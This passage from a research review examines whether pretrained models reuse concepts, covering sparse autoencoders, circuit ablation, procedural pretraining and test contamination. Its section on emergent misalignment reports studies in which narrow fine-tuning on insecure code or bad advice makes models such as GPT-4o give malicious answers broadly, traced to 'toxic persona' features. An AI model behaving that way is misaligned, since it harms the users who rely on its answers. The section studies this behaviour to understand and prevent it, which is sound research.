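Shuffling rules out chance, but it doesn't show what two models have in common. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make this point with an old problem from philosophy. If dogs trigger an internal state, and so do horses in poor light, correlation alone can't settle whether the state represents dogs or something broader. Similarly, two models might give a note the same neighbours because both group notes by diagnosis or both group them by length. Landau and Keren argue that what a state represents also depends on how the rest of the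 system uses it.

### Features that languages share

Neighbour lists don't identify individual concepts. To find those, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations *x* as a sum of features:

*x* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a feature's direction, each *z* is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but allows only a few features to be active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one property, such as denial.

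Translations are a good test of whether features represent meaning, because they express the same thing in different words. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers used a related tool to study Claude 3.5 Haiku while asking it for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

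That is unusually direct evidence that larger models share more concepts between contexts, but it compares only two models, which may differ in more than size. Researchers also have to extract features from each model separately, so a poorer set of features for the smaller model could make it appear to share less.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) measures the overlap in features between a text and its translation by dividing the number active in both by the number active in either. The overlap rose with the length of the text, which could happen simply because longer texts give more features a chance to become active by accident. To check this, the researchers compared the first and last sentences of English paragraphs with the same sentences in French. Accidental activity should give similar overlaps for both, but the last sentences usually overlapped more. In unrelated texts, the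 last sentences overlapped less than the first. The most likely explanation is that the model represents the meaning more fully once it has read more of the text. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

Open models also have features for grammar that work across languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They also trained probes for concepts such as gender, number and tense in up to 23 languages, and picked out the 32 features that influenced each probe most. For the same concept in different languages, these sets had up to about 21 features in common (an intersection over union of 50%). One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it, and the probes performed close to chance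 without the shared features.

Some overlap could come from features useful for any kind of grammar. Brinkmann and colleagues found that different concepts shared an average of 13.9% of their multilingual features, so these general features explain part of the overlap, but probably not most of it. The highest share they report is 40.6%, between masculine gender and singular number, which many languages mark with the same word ending.

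Llama and Aya both have eight billion parameters, so the study can't show whether size matters. Overlap was similar in the two models, although Llama was trained mainly on English and Aya was designed for 23 languages, which suggests that a balanced mix of languages isn't necessary. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on different mixes of languages and found that shared representations formed even when no language was dominant.

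### Readable features without learning

Researchers often judge a set of features by how easy they are to describe. A language model reads examples of text where a feature is active and writes an explanation. A language model then uses that explanation to judge whether the words marked in new examples are the words that activate the feature. If the judgements are accurate, the feature seems to represent something people can understand.

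Features from random networks can pass this test. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many cases, features from the trained and random models were about equally easy to explain. Among the smallest models, the random copies scored noticeably lower, but the gap narrowed in larger ones. Researchers who count interpretable features without this baseline could therefore attribute concepts to a large model that a random network of the same size would also seem to have.

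The random networks' features were simpler, though. In every layer, they mostly responded to one or a few tokens, whereas the trained models' features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A random network still receives different inputs for different words and passes some of that difference on, so it makes sense that an autoencoder can recover features for single words. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract features are as well as how readable.

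An autoencoder can also score well without finding a model's real features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. They mostly missed the rare features. This is a serious limitation for research on transfer, because Huang and colleagues' results suggest that larger models' advantage lies in rare features.

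Korznikov and colleagues then tested real language models, using autoencoders with parts fixed at or near random values. These scored 0.87 for readability and 0.69 for single features used as probes, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. But the baselines weren't entirely random. In one that matched the trained autoencoders on readability, each feature's direction could move until its cosine with its random starting point fell to 0.8. A direction at that limit has a learned part of length 0.6, which is large in a space with thousands of dimensions. The usual scores are therefore a poor test of whether an autoencoder has found good directions, though training may still help.

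Matching features between models needs the same kind of baseline. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) paired features from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B that were active on the same text, then compared the geometry of the two sets. Similarity reached 0.73 in the middle layers, but at most 0.034 for randomly paired features. This rules out chance pairing as the explanation, but the study did not include random networks. Features that respond to a single word would be easy to match between two untrained models, and might have similar geometry too.

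The findings on translation are harder to attribute to the simple features of a random network. A feature that responds only to the word "small" won't respond to its Chinese translation, so such features shouldn't produce much overlap between languages. Names, numbers and punctuation could produce some, but they would also appear in the unrelated texts that Anthropic used for comparison. Running the same test on random networks would settle whether the overlap depends on training. Nearest-neighbour agreement between text and image models is also hard to attribute to chance or width. Most of the apparent global convergence and the readability scores can't on their own support claims about learned concepts.

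Both of the stronger findings suggest that larger models share more structure, either across languages or with other models. But the researchers didn't adapt the models to new tasks, so they couldn't tell whether models with more shared structure transferred better. A hospital choosing between two models would learn more from a denial probe trained on recipes and tested on a few of the hospital's own notes than from either model's overall similarity score.

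## Interventions: removing or adding a representation to see whether transfer depends on it

A probe can't show whether a model uses what the probe finds. To test that, researchers change the activations and see whether the answers change too.

In ablation, researchers set an attention head, a neuron or a feature to zero, or remove a direction from the activations. If *x* is the list of activations and *d* is a direction of length 1, they replace *x* with *x* − (*x* · *d*)*d*, which leaves nothing along *d*. In steering, they add the direction instead, so *x* becomes *x* + α*d*, where α sets the strength. In patching, they swap in activations from a different input. For example, they run the model on "patient reports chest pain" and on "patient denies chest pain", copy one head's output from the first run into the second, and check whether the model's answer about whether the patient has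 chest pain moves from no towards yes. If it does, that head's output affects how the model handles denial.

Damaging any part of a model might lower its score, so these experiments need a matched random control. Suppose the hospital's model scores 90%, but only 60% without its supposed denial heads and 65% without the same number of random heads. Then only 5 of the 30 lost points are specific to the supposed denial heads. The control must also match how active the removed parts are, because removing ten features that are often active usually does more harm than removing ten that are rarely active.

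### Shared parts and shared methods

If two tasks depend on the same circuit, the model may be reusing a method. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and must predict "Matthew". In the other, it reads a list of three coloured objects and must give the colour of one of them. Both tasks involve detecting a repeated word and using the repetition to choose which earlier word to copy.

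Merullo and colleagues traced each circuit by patching, starting with the heads that directly affect the output and working backwards. The two circuits shared 25 of 32 heads. The model was perfect on the name task but gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time. Some heads that suppress the wrong name in the name task were also active in the colour task, but their signal was spread over all the colours. When the researchers adjusted four heads to work as they do in the name task, accuracy on colours rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the name circuit.

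The 78% is hard to interpret without knowing how much the circuits for unrelated tasks overlap. Merullo and colleagues point out that an earlier circuit for a "greater than" task had almost nothing in common with the name circuit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made the comparison for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they looked for the attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process each position separately) that ranked in the top 10% for importance in at least half of 1,000 examples.

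On most tasks, removing the task's own circuit did more damage than removing random parts of the model. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage, with a difference of only 0.7 percentage points for one method of finding circuits and 5.4 for another. When the circuits were made of single neurons, the differences were much larger, at 29.4 and 26.8 points. However, the important neurons varied so much between examples that the task's circuit typically covered only about 4% of those that mattered for any one example, compared with 78% or more for heads and blocks.

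Shared heads and blocks are therefore weak evidence that two tasks use the same concept. In one Llama model, 14 of the 17 parts common to all six tasks were MLP blocks, which may do general work that any task needs. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. This undermines the 78% figure, but it affects the rest of Merullo and colleagues' argument less. They counted only attention heads, whereas much of the overlap Li and Subramani found came from MLP blocks. Merullo and colleagues' repair experiment tested what the heads did as well as whether they mattered. Li and Subramani suggest that general-purpose parts could help models generalise.

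Different parts of a model can also do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits for subject-verb agreement from different sets of inputs. The circuits used different connections, but each worked almost as well on the other sets as on its own.

A better test is whether one task's circuit can perform another task. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) describes how to run this test. Researchers run the model on task A, leave the connections in task B's circuit unchanged, and replace the activations on all other connections with those from a corrupted input. They then divide the resulting score by the score that A's own circuit gets in the same test. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) measured this kind of transfer between circuits for different relations. Circuits transferred better between relations with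 similar meanings, but much of the apparent sharing came from a core of attention heads common to all the circuits.

Even a circuit that works for two tasks may not help a model learn the second one. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fully fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, question answering or translation, then tested them on the other tasks. Sharing important parts didn't improve performance on a different kind of task, and when two tasks shared many of them, training on one could make the model worse at the other. Fine-tuning may overwrite the parts that both tasks need. An and colleagues had a similar problem in their grammar experiment, where the model did better when they froze the heads that mattered most.

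### Features that support learning from a prompt

An MLP block can contain many features, so removing individual features is a more precise test. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2-2B. In one task, the prompt links pairs of words to arbitrary labels. For example, "produce" and "smell" might go with "find", and the model has to answer "find" when both words appear in a jumble. The model can't have learned these pairings during pretraining, but it may have learned how to look up a label in a prompt.

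Hoang and colleagues selected features that were active in at least 90% of examples and across a wide range of prompts, which excluded features for particular words. Nine features qualified with one type of autoencoder. The researchers used only examples the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing all nine features cut it to 18.4%. Removing nine random features of similar frequency and strength cut it to only 93.6%, averaged over 20 random choices.

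Some features mattered for more than one task. With the same autoencoder, the researchers identified five features for a task in which the model must find an earlier copy of a sequence and repeat the word that followed it. Four of these were also among the nine features for word labels. None of the features for tasks learned from the prompt appeared in a much larger set for recalling which country a city is in, although the researchers selected that set differently.

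The size of the effect depended heavily on the autoencoder. Across 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, removing the selected features lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 points, always more than the random controls did. The controls rule out general damage from removing equally active features as the explanation for the drop. But the selected features may also matter for unrelated tasks, and researchers would have to test the model on such tasks with the features removed to find out.

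This is good evidence that a few features help with several tasks the model learns from a prompt, but they don't quite fit the definition of a reusable concept. When Hoang and colleagues removed one feature in many contexts, the effect on the output rarely had a consistent direction. That makes sense for a feature involved in copying, since the word to copy keeps changing. The model may be reusing an operation rather than a concept, as it may have done in the grid puzzles.

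### Emergent misalignment as a test of reuse

Researchers can test whether learning depends on an existing representation by removing it while the model trains. This requires a case where narrow training changes behaviour on other tasks, such as emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect mostly disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it.

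The coding examples and the later questions have little in common except, perhaps, the kind of person who would give such answers. If a model has a general representation of a reckless or malicious character, training on the code could strengthen it and change the model's behaviour everywhere. This directly tests whether learning spreads through a concept the model already has, though it doesn't measure transfer as improvement over a from-scratch baseline.

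In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such a representation in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on bad advice about subjects such as health or car maintenance, and it again became broadly misaligned. They had trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activations for pretraining text. They used it to find the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning, then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that affected misalignment most strongly.

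Wang and colleagues called the strongest feature the toxic persona. In pretraining text, it responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. They suggest that the model learns many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice amplifies the ones who would give it. Because those characters also behave badly in other ways, the misalignment spreads beyond the advice. Fine-tuning on only about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

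The researchers chose these features after seeing what fine-tuning had changed, so the features could be a result of the broad change rather than its cause. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the representation before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical responses under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, so the difference in activations reflected the described speaker rather than the words. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference. The sets overlapped by 51%, compared with less than 0.1% for random directions.

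Nadaf then intervened on this subspace, which is the space those directions span, and measured how often the model gave broadly misaligned answers:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Add the subspace to the original model | Up to 45.4%, rising with strength | No misalignment with a random direction |
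| Remove the subspace from the gradients during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with the gradients unchanged |

When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations during training, the model couldn't use it while learning. Removing it from the gradients only stopped certain weights from changing along those directions, and the model could still reach the subspace through other changes. The two experiments also trained different sets of weights, so the place of removal wasn't the only difference between them. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations after ordinary fine-tuning, misalignment fell by only 36%. The subspace therefore seems to matter more for learning the behaviour than for producing it afterwards.

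This is close to the experiment that would show whether the hospital's model depends on its denial direction. Its serious weakness is that removing the subspace also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was training on, and its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero. Because the model never learned the narrow task, the experiment can't show whether the bad behaviour would have spread without the subspace. Nadaf notes that the two scores aren't independent, because they come from the same alignment rating, and that the intervention may have removed the ability to represent any bad character. The random control matched the number of directions but not how much of the model's activity they carried. It is also unclear whether the subspace came from pretraining, because the model had already gone through instruction training.

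### Related content and collapsing personas

If bad behaviour spreads by activating an existing persona, any text that strongly activates that persona might be enough to cause it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested this in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Steering a model with a single feature made up to 62% of its answers misaligned, while randomly chosen features had almost no effect. The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that activated the harmful features most, and many of these were about villains, manipulation or domination.

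Fine-tuning on these documents, cleaned up and paired with suitable prompts, didn't reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.58%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. A language model also wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, and training on these produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers with much less incoherence. Questions and answers based on random documents had a weaker effect, so the content of the original documents did matter, but it wasn't enough on its own to cause misalignment reliably.

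Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may connect an existing persona to the role of assistant, which stories about villains don't do. They couldn't tell whether the format or the machine-written style made the difference. Similarly, training the hospital's model on articles about heart disease might activate the right concepts without teaching it to connect them to the labels on the hospital's notes.

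Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, offer another explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to tell characters apart. They asked models from four families to answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 people, ten times per question. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent, although much of this change also occurred with secure code. Inside Qwen3-235B, differences between characters covered fewer dimensions after training on insecure code. The reduction was clearest at the final layer (10.5%) and small in most others.

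If this explanation is right, some of the broad misbehaviour comes from lost distinctions rather than from reusing a concept. But damage alone doesn't easily explain why adding Nadaf's subspace to an undamaged model produced coherent, malicious answers. Costa and Vicente say both processes could happen together. They measured changes after training but didn't intervene on them, so they can't say how much of the misalignment the collapse causes.

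### Whether the effect grows with model size

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, varied model size by fine-tuning 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on secure or insecure code. They then compared the two versions of each model. Only two models showed emergent misalignment in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. When they included GPT-4o, whose size they estimated, the correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67. After training on medical data, it was 0.90.

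Larger models therefore seem to generalise a narrow lesson more widely, which is what we would expect if they rely more on general concepts. But the models also differed in family, design and training, and the trend depends on a few very large ones. Bad advice also made 17–35% of answers misaligned in Vetter and colleagues' much smaller models, so the effect isn't limited to very large models. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite earlier results from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which the larger models seemed less misaligned, although that trend wasn't statistically significant.

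The timing of the misalignment is also ambiguous. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping early prevented it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about writing insecure code. The late change could therefore be damage from training too long. It could equally be a concept spreading, since An and colleagues' grammar training also kept improving transfer long after the model had learned the first task.

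Schreiber and Goldstein didn't remove or add any representations, and the intervention studies didn't isolate the effect of model size. Merullo and colleagues, Hoang and colleagues, and Nadaf each concentrated on one model. Vetter and colleagues found the strongest steering effect in their largest model, but that model was also from a newer generation than the next largest. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt removed a persona direction during fine-tuning at two other model sizes and that misalignment fell in both, but they used a different fine-tuning method.

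Li, Sen and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed attention patterns much less in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 1 billion. They think larger models may have more reusable features and need less adjustment. But the two models come from different releases, and a small change doesn't show that a model reused anything. A direct test would remove the same kind of subspace while fine-tuning several sizes of one model family, and check whether the larger models lose more of their ability to generalise.

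## Changing and tracing the pretraining data

Researchers can study where a direction in a model came from by changing the pretraining data or by tracing the model's answers back to particular texts. Removing the direction from a finished model can't show this. Both methods also test two rivals to the idea that pretrained models do well on new tasks because they reuse concepts. One is that much of the benefit of pretraining has little to do with concepts. The other is that the tasks weren't really new, because the training data contained them or very similar ones.

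### Benefits that need no concepts

An early challenge came from medical imaging, where researchers commonly started from networks pretrained on the everyday photographs of ImageNet. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, trained networks to detect eye disease from photographs of the retina. They scored each network by how often it ranked a diseased eye above one that needed no urgent care. With about 200,000 images, pretraining raised the score of the largest network, ResNet-50, from 96.4% to 96.7%, and smaller networks gained almost nothing. With only 5,000 images, pretraining mattered more:

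| Network | From scratch | Pretrained | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (24 million parameters) | 92.2% | 94.6% | 2.4 points |
| CBR-LargeT (8.5 million) | 93.6% | 93.9% | 0.3 points |
| CBR-LargeW (8.4 million) | 93.6% | 93.7% | 0.1 points |

The largest network gained the most from pretraining, mainly because it did worst without it. It scored 1.4 points lower than CBR-LargeT when trained from scratch and 0.7 points higher after pretraining, so two thirds of its extra gain came from its weaker baseline.

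Raghu and colleagues also trained some networks from random weights that matched the pretrained weights only in scale. These networks learned much faster than usual, even though they had none of the pretrained features. Useful features seemed to survive fine-tuning only in the lowest layers, and even that was hard to establish because ResNet-50's lowest layer changed little during training whether it started from pretrained or random weights. A small change during fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that a large model is reusing what it learned. This weakens Li, Sen and colleagues' suggestion that larger language models need less adjustment because they have more reusable features.

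Two other studies raised similar doubts. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning*, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) cut images into blocks and shuffled them, which destroys object shapes but keeps colours and fine textures. Pretraining still helped on the shuffled images, so some of its benefit came from low-level statistics. Krishna and colleagues (2021) found that summarisation models pretrained on documents made of random character strings performed nearly as well as models pretrained on real text.

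However, pretraining hardly helped on the full retina dataset, so there was little gain to explain. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) looked at cases where pretraining helped a lot and found that weight statistics couldn't account for most of the gain. The gain was also larger where there was more evidence of feature reuse. Scale and low-level statistics may therefore explain most of the gain only when it is small.

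### Brackets, sorting and self-written programs

More recent studies use procedural data, which is meaningless data generated by a simple algorithm. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on six kinds of procedural data, including nested brackets, sequences to copy, sequences with repeated items to remove, and a row of cells that changes step by step under a fixed rule. They then fine-tuned the models on tasks such as addition, sorting and finding an item in a list.

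Each kind of data helped with different skills. For instance, nested brackets greatly improved recall, a task where the model sees 30 pairs of symbols and must give the partner of one of them. This may be because a model has to look back for the matching opening bracket to predict a closing one. But brackets that must match but needn't be properly nested didn't help with recall, and Shinnick and colleagues can't explain the difference.

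Often only part of the pretrained network was useful. After pretraining on copying, the full model scored 18.8% on recall. Keeping only its attention layers and resetting everything else before fine-tuning raised the score to 99.0%. The other layers seem to have learned things specific to copying that interfered with recall.

The researchers also shuffled the weights within each layer to test whether their scale could explain the gains. Most of the benefit disappeared for recall and addition, but some remained for sorting and language modelling. Scale therefore explains part of the gains on some tasks, but these models had also learned something specific.

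*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on procedural data before ordinary text, code or mathematics. Procedural data equal to only 0.1–0.3% of the main dataset improved the results. With it, models reached the same loss using 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. Adding more procedural data didn't reliably improve the results further. Most of the benefit for pure code came from the attention layers, while the MLP layers mattered more for natural language.

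The model can't have learned about chest pain or denial from sorting random symbols, so any gain must come from more general abilities, such as looking back at earlier tokens or keeping track of order. These abilities are closer to the operations Hoang and colleagues found in Gemma than to reusable concepts in the usual sense, because they don't represent a property of the input.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, removed even the hand-picked rules. They trained two randomly initialised transformers together, a generator and a learner. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language that can in principle express any computation. The researchers run each program, and the learner trains to predict the program's output byte by byte. They reward the generator for output that would push the learner's weights in the same direction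 as its recent learning. Output that the learner has mastered would barely change the weights, and random noise would push them in unrelated directions, so neither should bring much reward.

The generator soon wrote programs that produced Fibonacci numbers and powers of three. Cowsik and colleagues found neither sequence among 164 million randomly sampled programs. As they used more compute for self-play, the learner got steadily better at predicting real text, code, images, speech and melodies, although it had never trained on any of them. It could also pick up simple tasks, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers, from examples in its input. The researchers used samples of web text and DNA to choose the training settings but never to update the weights.

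They propose splitting the data term of a scaling law in two:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D_c*ᵝ + *C*/*D_u*ᵞ.

*N* is again the number of parameters, and *E* is the loss that remains however much the model grows or trains. *D_c* is the amount of information specific to the world that produced the data, such as which drugs treat angina, and *D_u* is the amount of structure shared by many kinds of data, such as repetition and nesting. Self-play can increase only *D_u*. As compute increased, the loss fell at rates comparable to those of models trained on natural data. The researchers cautiously suggest that this shared structure may account for an important part of the usual gains from scaling.

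Similar rates don't show that the causes are the same. Without specific information, the loss would also level off at a higher value. The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and pretraining on an artificial grammar worked better than self-play on text and code but worse on images, speech and music. The experiment shows that a model can learn something useful for real text without seeing any, but the hospital would still have to teach such a model what "denies" means.

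### What happens when real text is plentiful

Ordinary pretraining text also contains nesting, repetition and order, so a model may learn these operations without training on brackets. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) tested whether procedural data adds anything to training on real text. They first reproduced an earlier result in which training on cellular automata, grids that change according to a rule, lowered perplexity by 5.4%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss fell by about 0.056 nats. They then changed the scale of the random numbers that set the initial token embeddings. This change alone lowered the perplexity of the model trained without cellular automata by 9.0%, and the automata no longer gave any advantage.

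With the best initialisation for each method, brackets and cellular automata still helped a 336-million-parameter model when it had only 50 or 100 million tokens of real text. By a billion tokens, the gain was within the normal variation between runs. Even 50 million tokens is far more text than 200 clinical notes.

Those comparisons gave the procedural models extra compute. When Stern and colleagues kept total compute fixed, procedural pretraining never lowered the loss on real text. With only 100 million tokens of text, repeating that text worked better than any procedural data they tried. Brackets and cellular automata also didn't help an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens in total.

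At the smallest compute budget, starting pretraining with an artificial language of declarations and references raised some benchmark scores, and the average rose from 0.088 to 0.108. But starting with a different collection of web text raised the average to 0.106, so the improvement may have had little to do with the artificial language.

Models also began losing their skill with brackets, cellular automata or code as soon as they started training on ordinary text. Mixing in procedural data throughout training prevented this loss but didn't clearly improve their predictions of real text. A model could forget how to predict brackets and still keep a general tendency to use earlier text. Stern and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the loss, because skill with code also declined, even though code shares many words with ordinary text.

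These results don't directly refute Jiang and colleagues, whose models still benefited on datasets of up to 10.5 billion tokens. Stern and colleagues didn't test the sorting and set operations used in those large runs. But Jiang and colleagues' control, shuffling the pretrained weights, shows only that the weights contained useful structure. It doesn't show that the ordinary model had a good starting point, so it doesn't answer the criticism about initialisation. To settle the question, someone would have to repeat the large experiments with a better initialisation.

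A model's input processing can also determine which properties of the pretraining data matter. Bae and Cha (2026), in *Structure, Dimensionality, and Distribution Shape*, generated artificial signals and varied how strongly they were related, how many independent sources they had, and whether their values followed a bell curve or came in rare spikes. The shape of the distribution made no difference to transfer in a model that rescaled every stretch of signal before processing it, but mattered a great deal in another that took raw recordings of brain cells. Switching the rescaling on or off, with the same model and data, changed the effect of the shape 5.3-fold.

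Researchers had recorded the brain cells while animals watched moving stripes in one of eight orientations. The second model identified the orientation 40.7% of the time after pretraining on artificial signals shaped like real recordings, 38.6% after pretraining on real recordings and 30.2% without pretraining. The difference between the first two results could be due to chance. The artificial recordings also kept the format of real ones and each cell's average and spread. Bae and Cha didn't test language models, but the principle should apply to them in some form. For example, if the hospital's software put every note into lower case, anything the model had learned about capital letters would be useless.

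### Practising the test task

Even a model pretrained entirely on real text may score well because its training included practice on the test's format. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from contamination. Developers may legitimately add question-and-answer pairs to the pretraining data, or choose the mixture that scores best on benchmarks, without including any test questions. A model trained this way will look better at new tasks than one trained on plain web text.

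They compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. They modelled accuracy as

accuracy = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*.

*C* is pretraining compute, *c* is the point at which scores start to rise, *r* is the score from guessing, and *N* here is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the newer models' lead at equal compute. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 mathematics problems, and estimated θ again. As a check, they fine-tuned only some of the older models on this data, and then all of them.

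| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead over older ones | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same lead after all models practised | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Lead of older models with practice over those without | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| The same lead after all models practised | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested models on ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no clear lead over older ones when scored on the probability they gave to each possible answer, but they did much better when asked to pick from a list of the same answers. Memorised test questions would be unlikely to help in only one format, so the newer models had probably learned how to answer multiple-choice questions.

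Models with more pretraining compute still did better after all the models had practised, so practice doesn't fully explain the benefit of scale. It does explain some of the thresholds, because with more practice, scores began to rise at much smaller scales. This happened even on MMLU, where changing the scoring method hadn't removed the jump. Before practice, small models may have learned some of the answers but been unable to produce them.

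Choosing pretraining text that resembles the test has a similar effect. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web pages by their similarity to a benchmark's training questions and keeps the most similar. Across more than 500 models, this method needed about half the compute to match a strong existing selection method, and it improved results on nine of ten tasks. The training data excluded text that overlapped with the test questions, and even the best-matching pages were only moderately similar to the benchmark questions.

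When they selected pages to resemble 39 other benchmarks instead, their models still did at least as well on the original ten as models trained with the existing method. Some of the benefit carried over to tasks they hadn't targeted. Larger models also did best with a less strict selection. The best choice was the top 3% of text for small training runs and, by extrapolation, about the top 30% for runs with a thousand times more compute. Huang and colleagues' theory could explain this, since a larger model has room for rarer features and should benefit more from varied text. But the larger runs also used more data, and a narrow selection runs out sooner, which could explain the result too.

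### Copies of the test

Contamination is harder to defend, and it can produce a false effect of model size. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text containing up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Ten copies or fewer barely changed the scores, but the scores jumped at around 100. For the largest model, 100 copies make up about 2% of the pretraining data.

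The models had memorised the solutions. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. If a public test has leaked into the training data, a larger model may therefore appear to transfer better only because it has memorised more.

The uncontaminated models solved almost none of the problems, so the experiment can't show what contamination does to a model that can already do some mathematics. Such a model might learn a general method from a leaked solution. Training the models for longer on fresh text weakened the effect of the copies, and so did making them choose words more randomly when answering.

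Loss is much more sensitive to contamination than accuracy is. A single copy of the test set in the pretraining data usually lowered test loss below the level a fitted scaling law predicts for unlimited training on clean text. Studies that measure transfer by loss therefore have to account for contamination too small to affect the number of correct answers.

Small amounts of contamination are also hard to detect. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used pairs of eight-billion-parameter models that differed only in whether their developers had inserted test questions into the training data. Standard detection methods scored between 0.52 and 0.56 (0.5 is guessing) for questions inserted once, but at least 0.97 for questions inserted 64 or 256 times. They recommend that developers insert a few known test questions and compare the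 model's behaviour on these and on clean questions to correct its score. As few as ten inserted questions were enough for the simplest correction methods.

The hospital can't do this with a model someone else trained, but its developers can at least check their own data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check that compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. *Joint or Per-Option?* (Stekel, October 2026) reports how much difference such a check can make. Stekel trained six small models to choose between listed options and tested them on two outside benchmarks. Only 4 of the 22 datasets in one benchmark were unseen, meaning that their source wasn't in the training data and fewer than 0.5% of their test items overlapped with it. In the other benchmark, 145 of 209 tasks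 were unseen.

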